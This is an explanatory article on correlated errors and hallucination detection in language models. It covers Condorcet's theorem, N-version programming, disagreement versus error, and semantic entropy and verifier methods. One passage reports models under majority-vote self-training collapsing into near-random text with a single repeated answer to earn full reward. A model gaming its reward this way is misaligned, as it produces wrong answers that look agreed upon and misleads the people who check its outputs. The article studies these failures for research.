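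We could try to restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Among trials with the same evidence, we learn nothing new about the evidence from one juror's error, so the votes may be independent. But in some trials, the evidence includes a convincing witness who lies, and each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding jurors then makes a wrong verdict more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two premises. Independence is plausible only if we hold many facts fixed, but then it is no longer plausible that each juror is right more than half the time.

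*Agreement Overstates Evidence* puts a number on the dependence for ten language models that act as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the paper estimates that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the average of *n* equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

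As *n* grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Dependence was even stronger among the paper's most accurate judges, including judges from different providers.

The formula treats every pair of judges alike, but a vote's performance depends on more than the average correlation. Errors that most of the panel shares can swing a majority, while errors confined to a small group may not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that different voting methods work better for each pattern, and recommends choosing the method on trusted examples before applying it to new data.

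### Why separate work produces shared errors

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some of them proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote on the output. They called this N-version programming, and they hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that hope can fail even if the teams never communicate. Their model starts from a function θ(*x*), the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on input *x*. A hard input has a high θ. If we pick two programs at random, each fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and both do with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives the joint failure rate:

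*w* = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though no programmer copied another. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

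A wider spread in difficulty has a much larger effect. Suppose each model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 80 easy questions and a 20% chance on each of 20 hard ones. Average accuracy is 80%, as in the earlier cases, but *w* is now 0.13 instead of 0.04. On questions with two possible answers, a majority of three models is right 81.5% of the time and a majority of five 81.1%. As the panel grows, accuracy falls back towards 80%, instead of approaching 100% as it would under Condorcet's theorem, because a very large panel gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

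Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they worked through hypothetical cases. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If programs failed independently, five would be enough to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Under the model, seventeen are needed, because the failures are rare but concentrated on the same small set of inputs.

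In another case, a few inputs each cause more than half of the programs to fail. A panel of seven programs then fails least often, and larger panels fail more often, though still less often than a single program. In other cases, the panel fails more often than a single program. But if no input causes more than half of the programs to fail, a majority vote is on average better than a single program, so the model is not a reason to reject voting in general.

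*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends this work to include the effect of debugging. Testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse, which reduces the benefit of comparing them.

### A test with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Together with its intermediate results, it had to report 241 yes/no values per input.

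Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A single wrong value, or a crash, counted as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, we would expect about 126 joint failures given the programs' individual failure rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the researchers' chosen significance level.

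Some of the shared errors came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the task's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. Students from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain the result. In a questionnaire, the programmers also named similar parts of the task as the hardest, which fits the idea that difficulty lies partly in the problem.

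Programs that shared a misunderstanding did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but only eight inputs triggered these failures in more than one program. The rest of a program's code affects which inputs reveal a fault. Comparing outputs can therefore expose some misconceptions that several programs share.

Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so their figure corresponds to *w* in the formula, not to *ws*. Comparing outputs could have flagged the joint failures in which the outputs differed. Still, their result undermined a practice of the time. Some engineers tested pairs of programs on many inputs and assumed the output was correct whenever the programs agreed, which saved them from working out the right answers. A fault common to both programs could go unnoticed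 in such a test.

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment was limited to a single task and to programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They did not conclude that comparing programs is useless. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 already compared two programs and disconnected if the outputs differed too much, and the crew could then fly on with backup procedures. Disagreement is enough for that purpose because the system can disconnect without identifying which program is wrong.

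### When disagreement equals error

If two models have the same error rate *e*, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, when they give identical answers, to 2*e*, when they never miss the same question. But researchers found image classifiers whose disagreement rate was close to *e*, which made it possible to estimate the error rate without labels.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same type of neural network twice and counted how often the two copies assigned different labels to new images. This disagreement rate nearly equaled the networks' error rate, even when both networks saw the same data and differed only in their random starting values or in the order of the examples. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had already observed the near-equality for networks trained on separate data.

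The table gives averages over 100 networks, which they trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

| How the two networks differed | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting values only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

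In the experiments where models shared training data, disagreement somewhat underestimated the error, which was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

Two models with error rate *e* disagree at a rate of 2*e* − *w*(1 + *s*), which equals *e* only if *w*(1 + *s*) = *e*. Neither worked case meets this condition. Both pairs have an error rate of 20%, but the independent pair disagrees on 35% of questions and the correlated pair on 16%.

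Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is all the networks that the training procedure could produce, and its probability for a label is the share of them that choose it. For example, suppose all the images show cats or dogs. On an image that 90% of the networks label "cat", two random networks disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90 of every 100 such images show cats, and a random network gets 10% of those wrong, which makes 9 errors. It gets 90% of the 10 dog images wrong, which makes another 9, so the error rate is also 18%.

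For any other share *q*, both rates are 2*q*(1 − *q*), so they are also equal across all the images together. In a calibrated ensemble, the true labels within each such group of images have the same distribution as the networks' labels. Comparing a network with the truth therefore gives the same average result as comparing it with another network.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a shorter proof that makes the result seem less surprising. If a model gives label *k* the probability *p*ₖ, two independent draws match with probability Σ*p*ₖ². This is also the accuracy the model should have if its probabilities are right. The disagreement rate is therefore the model's prediction of its own error, which is correct by definition when the model is calibrated.

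Otherwise, the disagreement rate can be far below the error rate, as in an example from their paper. Suppose that label A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%, but a model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. Two draws from the model differ 32% of the time, while a single draw is wrong 62% of the time.

Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular. Calibration on one set of images doesn't guarantee calibration on another, and checking it on a new set requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Those labels would be enough to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

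Experiments also support the objection. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new images from the same collection and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. In both tests, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern of worsening calibration on two other image collections. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the inputs where a user would most want an estimate of error.

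Even so, disagreement remained informative in their experiments. The actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost in a straight line as disagreement increased. The calibration measures don't explain why disagreement tracked error so well. Jiang and colleagues had also found that error and disagreement often stayed equal when the type of image changed. They trained networks on one of four styles (photos, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general image collection, the equality held approximately in all but three pairings, one of which was training on photos and testing on sketches. A user with only unlabelled data can't tell whether their case is such an exception.

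### Applying the theory to language models

The lower bound and the formula apply unchanged to language models as long as each question has one right answer and the matching rule works. If the rule treats a correct answer and its paraphrase as different, even the lower bound fails.

The disagreement equality also applies to resampling, since Jiang and colleagues note that it holds for two draws from any single calibrated model. For example, a model might give the three candidate answers to each question in a set probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching how often each candidate is correct. At a temperature of 1, two samples disagree 54% of the time and a sample is wrong 54% of the time. At 0.5, samples disagree 35% of the time but are wrong 47% of the time. At 0, they never disagree, but 40% are wrong. So if the provider has set a low temperature, the disagreement rate understates the error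 rate even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also rules out self-consistent errors, because any answer a calibrated model gives with probability 1 must be right. A model that makes self-consistent errors is therefore miscalibrated, and if it makes many, its error rate will be well above its disagreement rate. Even when the two rates are equal, the equality applies only to the set of questions as a whole. Jiang and colleagues point out that on individual images, disagreement is often higher or lower than the chance of error, and that these differences cancel only in the total.

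The model of Eckhardt and Lee fits resampling closely because, for a fixed question, separate samples are independent draws, and θ is the chance that a sample is wrong. A self-consistent error occurs on a question where θ is 1. More samples give a better estimate of the model's distribution of answers, but if the most likely answer is wrong, they also make that answer more likely to win the vote.

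Different language models probably don't answer independently, even when the question is fixed. Eckhardt and Lee assume that each program is a separate random draw from the same population. Chen and colleagues observe that language models share training text, benchmarks and synthetic data, and that developers train some models on the output of others. These shared influences can make models fail together more often than question difficulty alone would.

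When models make the same error, it is hard to tell whether they share a misconception or the question is hard for all of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three sets of questions about what one can infer from short texts. All 32 contradicted the human label on 38, 8 and 4 questions in the three sets, while far fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper notes that unequal difficulty could also produce such clusters, so the counts don't show that the models share a particular flaw. The cause matters when choosing which models to combine, because a model with different training might avoid an inherited misconception but would still struggle with a question that is hard for every model.

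## Experiments that sample one model several times

Researchers need a way to turn a set of resampled answers into a single error score. The best-known score is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. *Nature* published the journal version a year later.

### How semantic entropy works

The software samples several answers to a question, usually ten, at a temperature above zero and groups them by meaning. Each answer joins an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other. Otherwise, it starts a new group.

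Next, the software gives each group a probability. The probability of a single answer *s* to question *x* is the product of its token probabilities. Adding up the answers in a group *C* gives the probability of that meaning:

p(*C* | *x*) = Σ p(*s* | *x*), summed over the answers *s* in *C*

The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(*C* | *x*) log p(*C* | *x*)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.03 nats (units of entropy using the natural logarithm). If we merge the first two answers because they mean the same thing, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50 nats. The difference is uncertainty about phrasing, which has nothing to do with whether the model knows the capital.

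Nobody can list every answer that a model might give, so the software has to estimate the group probabilities from the samples. The simplest estimate, discrete semantic entropy, ignores the token probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples. If ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers fall into one group, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each falls into its own group. This version can be computed from the text of the answers alone, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

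Each question gets a single score, which applies to every answer sampled for it. In the example, the score is 0.80 whether the group of seven is right or wrong, and it would still be 0.80 if the system returned the lone outlier.

### The first results

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered trivia, general knowledge and biomedical questions, questions from search-engine users, and arithmetic word problems. Each answer was about a sentence long, and the models had no documents to consult.

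Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on graded answers using the model's internal states. A method called P(True), which shows the model its answer next to alternatives and measures the probability it gives to the word "True", averaged 0.70. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve as models grew.

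One of their examples shows the kind of error that the method catches. The protein STARD10 transfers lipids, but when asked about its function, Llama 2 70B gave answers involving the mTOR signalling pathway, the cell's skeleton, meiosis and the breakdown of lipids. Each answer was fluent and specific, so a reader who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They extracted 150 factual claims and checked each by hand. Regenerating a sentence and comparing the versions doesn't work well here, because one version might cover the person's family and the next their profession. So for each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and computed the entropy over those answers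 and the original claim. They averaged the entropy across a claim's questions to get its error score. This score had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model is confabulating if it names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. They don't count errors that come from a learned misconception or from reasoning badly in the same way each time, and they say that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

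They also argued that confabulations were a main category of error in practice, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier even though the classifier could in principle spot other errors too. This was a reasonable inference about 2023 models, but the mix of errors may change as models improve.

### SelfCheckGPT and long texts

Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It samples several additional responses to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the main response by how well the additional responses support it. It compares the sentence with each whole sample, so unlike the biography method, it doesn't require any questions to be written.

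In the version that uses an entailment classifier, the score is the average probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. Suppose a sentence in a biography gives someone's birthplace as Lyon, and the classifier assigns five samples contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The sentence scores 0.70. A sentence that every sample supports scores close to 0. Other versions compare the texts with BERTScore, count shared word sequences, or prompt a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence.

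A related framework, *SelfCheck-Eval*, has a module that needs only word counts and word embeddings. It counts how often each word occurs in the samples and the response together, adds one to every count, and treats improbable words as suspicious. In 1,000 words of text with a vocabulary of 300, a word that occurs 20 times scores 4.1, the negative logarithm of its probability, 21/1,300. A word that occurs once scores 6.5. The module also pools words with nearly identical embeddings. Its weakness is that a correct detail that the other samples leave out looks just like an invented one.

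Li and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHalDet, includes two versions of SelfCheckGPT applied to whole responses, one using BERTScore and the other using entailment. On news summaries, the entailment version had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the model. The BERTScore version did better on requests that require the model to call a software tool, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that the method used to compare samples with the answer made a large difference. On Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.76 when a language model judged whether the samples supported the answer, but only 0.54 when it counted shared word sequences.

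### Comparisons with cheaper signals

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, so resampling has to detect errors better than signals available from a single answer. One of these signals is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Another is the probability the model assigns to "False" when prompted to evaluate its own answer, a method called self-evaluation. A developer with access to the model's internal states (the numbers it computes to produce each token) can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise wrong answers from those states.

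Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe without graded answers. They drew ten samples per question, computed the semantic entropy and split the questions into a high and a low group. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the group from the model's internal states for a single answer. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples. It can even use the state just before the model starts to write, which lets it estimate how much the answers would vary without generating one. In their tests, these probes generalized to new tasks better than probes trained on graded answers, but they still did worse than computing semantic entropy from samples.

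OpenHalDet includes all of these signals. The table gives their average AUROC over its question-answering datasets.

| Error signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
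| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on graded answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy is the weakest signal in the table for three of the four models, and its scores are far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. OpenHalDet's setup differed from theirs in that it drew half as many samples and included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage.

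Semantic entropy did even worse on school mathematics, scoring 0.51 to 0.62, while simple word overlap between the same samples scored 0.69 to 0.82. The answers in that test are worked solutions. If the entailment classifier treats each solution as a separate meaning, every question gets the same entropy, ln 5, whether the final number is right or wrong. That would explain the scores near 0.5, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

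Perplexity is not a safe substitute either. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it did much worse than semantic entropy on Mistral-7B's answers to search questions. How the methods rank seems to depend on the model and the task at least as much as on the idea behind each method.

Oddly, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy did better than semantic entropy itself on three of the four models. Entropy from five samples is noisy, and a probe trained on many questions may average out some of the noise. The result contradicts what Kossen and colleagues found with ten samples.

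*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports an even lower figure, an AUROC of 0.53 for semantic entropy, from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters that each answered 150 questions. A plain measure of the overlap in claims between samples reached 0.64, and having the model rate its own claims reached 0.69. The original semantic entropy score had an AUROC of 0.47 because it ranked right answers as slightly more suspicious than wrong ones. Cherif reversed it to get 0.53, but someone without the correct answers would not know to do that.

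His explanation is that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and vary more when they are right. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because people often answer them with misconceptions, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original direction worked better. Reversing helped most on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the models made only 5 errors in 200 answers. These results are weak evidence about semantic entropy in either direction.

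### Reasoning models

Most of the evidence on resampling comes from small open models that answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before each answer, so sampling it ten times takes a lot of compute.

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on about 800 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks. The models included the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open GPT OSS 120B. On multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy amounts to counting how many of the ten samples gave each option, so the entailment step hardly matters.

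| Error signal | Samples per question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 1 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 |
| Confidence that the model states | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length and stated confidence together | 1 | 0.78 |
| SELFDOUBT | 1 | 0.79 |

SELFDOUBT combines a model's stated confidence with a count of hedges in its reasoning, such as "maybe". It divides the number of hedges by one plus the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me verify". About a quarter of the answers had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96% of those were correct, compared with about 80% of all answers.

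Semantic entropy still helps detect errors in reasoning models, but asking the model once how confident it is worked about as well. Semantic entropy looked better as a basis for selective answering. Averaged over every possible share of withheld questions, the accuracy of the remaining answers was 90% with either semantic entropy or SELFDOUBT, and semantic entropy was slightly ahead on the three commercial models. The results don't cover free-text answers or the flagship models released in the summer of 2026.

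### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors resampling cannot expose. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to test whether all 16 answers meant the same thing. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 matched, and as inconsistent otherwise.

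The temperature affects this count. Suppose each answer is one token, and at a temperature of 1 a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and a single alternative the other 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 94%, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is about 40%, compared with under 4% at a temperature of 1. Some of the self-consistent errors in the study would therefore probably stop being self-consistent at a higher temperature, but errors that the model makes with near certainty would not.

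Tan and colleagues applied the definition to nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling therefore catches a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes, because a higher proportion of them are self-consistent.

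One experiment tested how well existing signals detect errors, using two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. One set contained only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Error signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
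| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free signals at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. The pattern held for all four models tested this way and for trivia questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

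The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has an entropy of zero or close to it. Its entropy can equal that of a right answer but is rarely higher. If 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy, and each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.46. It is more useful to know that the other signals, including the probe, also got worse. A model that repeats an error also tends to give it a high probability, and even the model's internal states look more like those for a correct answer.

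A single AUROC can mislead because it is an average over wrong answers. If the right answers in the two test sets are comparable, any mixture of their wrong answers gives semantic entropy an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.88. The AUROC is 0.80, close to the *Nature* result, if one error in five is self-consistent, and 0.67 if half are. The same detector can therefore become much less useful when the developer replaces the model with a better one.

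One proposed fix uses information that semantic entropy discards. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, then converts the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Logits of 10 and 5, for example, give the same probabilities as 2 and −3. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) compute their error score from the logits themselves, so two questions can get different scores even when all the samples for each one agree. They report that the method detects errors better than semantic entropy on several benchmarks, but it can't be used on models that provide only text.

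### Reading the answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues looked for the missing information in a different model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. So they gave the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's internal states as it read the answer. The final error score combines the two probes:

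score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing values on a separate set of graded questions.

For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, adding the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Across the four models and two datasets, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. When the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the gains were larger, from 0.05 to 0.10. This test is closer to real use, where a developer rarely has graded answers to the questions people will ask.

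A larger verifier might help simply because it can answer more of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues examined this by trying four verifiers on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.83.

| Verifier | AUROC of the combined score | Best weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 1.00 |
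| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Size clearly matters, but both 3B models helped a little even though they are less than half the size of the model they were checking. At each size, the Llama verifier did slightly better than the one from Qwen's own family. The margins are only about 0.01, so this is weak evidence that different training helps.

For the largest Qwen verifier, the best weight was 1, so the first model's internal states added nothing. A developer could use a verifier alone on answers from a closed commercial model, since it needs only their text. But unlike resampling, the method requires graded answers for training.

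### Training a model to agree with itself

All these experiments treat the model as fixed, but training can change how much its samples vary. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question, software assigns a reward, usually by checking the answer against the correct one, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without using correct answers. They had the model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. At about the same time, Zuo and colleagues developed TTRL, a similar method that trains a model on the very questions it has to answer.

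Rewarding the model for agreement among its 32 answers to each problem worked surprisingly well at first. Accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets it matched what the model achieved when training on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The researchers found that the outputs were nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem, which earned full reward because all 32 answers agreed.

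*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science problems. On a problem about a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On one about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0.

Disagreement between samples becomes a weaker sign of error well before such a collapse. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, a model might face 100 questions with two candidate answers each, and give the right answer with probability 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30. Its accuracy is 54%, and two samples disagree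 48% of the time. If training pushes the probability of every majority answer to 1, accuracy rises to 70% and disagreement falls to zero. The model then gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 30 questions, so resampling can't detect those errors.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, one for matching the majority answer among the model's samples and one for matching the correct answer. The share of samples that gave the majority answer grew much faster with the majority reward, but accuracy did not improve to match. A rise in agreement during training with that reward is therefore poor evidence that the model is learning.

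Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of graded problems to find when accuracy peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes agreement harder to fake by comparing answers to a problem with answers to a reworded version of it. On three small Qwen models, majority-vote training eventually caused a sharp drop in accuracy, while training with this method stayed stable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, which is designed to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the samples and intervene before a wrong majority takes over. The survey adds that the reward in such methods still comes from the model's own answers, so it can't guarantee that they are correct.

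These experiments all used Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. They don't show that any commercial model has lost its variation in this way. But users generally don't know what rewards a provider used in training, so the accuracy of agreed answers measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li tried training models to make more varied errors. They had noticed that Llama-3-8B produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of the questions it got wrong in one dataset. This training helped more than increasing randomness during sampling.

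The researchers used two kinds of training data. In the supervised version, each question comes with several correct answers that differ only in wording, and the model learns to produce all of them. In the preference version, the model learns to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near-copies. Neither version teaches the model to give different facts. The researchers hoped that a model no longer tied to one phrasing would show uncertainty about facts it hasn't learned.

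After supervised training, answers varied more in meaning overall, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. With the threshold set to flag 20% of correct answers, the share of errors that semantic entropy missed fell from 34% to 19% on search-engine questions and from 30% to 22% on questions based on Wikipedia.

As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, with one answer per question. The table shows the results on trivia questions, which make the earlier findings harder to interpret.

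| Training | Llama-3-8B: AUROC | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 69.3% | 0.732 | 58.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.775 | 55.5% | 0.803 | 48.0% |
| Varied wordings, supervised | 0.807 | 60.8% | 0.805 | 51.8% |
| Varied wordings, preference | 0.816 | 69.5% | 0.807 | 58.8% |

For Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain in AUROC, while accuracy fell by more than ten points. A model that loses knowledge makes new errors, and if those errors vary from sample to sample, they are easy to detect and raise the AUROC. Some of the supervised version's gains may come from this effect, since that version also lowered accuracy on trivia.

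The preference version is more convincing because it raised the AUROC on trivia for both models without reducing accuracy, but it was less reliable elsewhere. On the Wikipedia questions, it lowered Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.708 to 0.698, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.749.

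## Experiments that compare different models

Resampling can't expose self-consistent errors, so some methods bring in a second model.

### Adding another model's samples

*SAC3* (2023) was an early method of this type. It samples answers from the model under test and from a second model, called the verifier. It then rewords the question, samples both models again for each rewording, and computes a consistency score from all the answers. With five samples per model and three rewordings, checking one answer takes 40 samples. *CrossCheckGPT* (2024) also compares text generated by several independent models. Gorbett and Jana describe its aim as ranking hallucinations, not predicting whether a particular answer is correct.

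*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) later introduced consortium entropy, which extends semantic entropy to samples from several models. If one model answers "1942" five times and another answers "1941" five times, each model's own entropy is zero, but the entropy of the ten answers together is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested how much better error detection could get using only one model's samples. They drew ten samples per question, had an entailment classifier score every pair, and trained a neural network on graded answers to predict errors from those scores. The network's performance is an estimate of the best that any formula could do with the same scores, and the best existing formula came close to it in each setting they tried. The network detected errors better when they also gave it entailment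 scores between the model's samples and samples from a second model, the verifier.

A weighted average did almost as well as the network:

error score = (1 − λ) *D*ₛₑₗ𝒻 + λ *D*₍cross₎

Here *D*ₛₑₗ𝒻 is one minus the average entailment score among the first model's samples, and *D*₍cross₎ is one minus the average score between its samples and the verifier's. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

Sampling a large verifier on every question takes a lot of compute, so Xue and colleagues also tested a two-stage check. If the first model's samples vary very little, the system accepts the answer. If they vary a lot, it flags the answer as an error. It samples the verifier only when the variation is in between, and flags the answer if the two models' samples differ by more than a set threshold.

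They tested this on three sets of factual questions, using 20 pairings of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on two datasets and 0.07 on the third. The savings were modest. The system had to call the verifier on 72% to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset, to keep 95% of the gain, and on 40% to 49% to keep 70% of it. The method also needs graded questions to choose the thresholds, although thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset.

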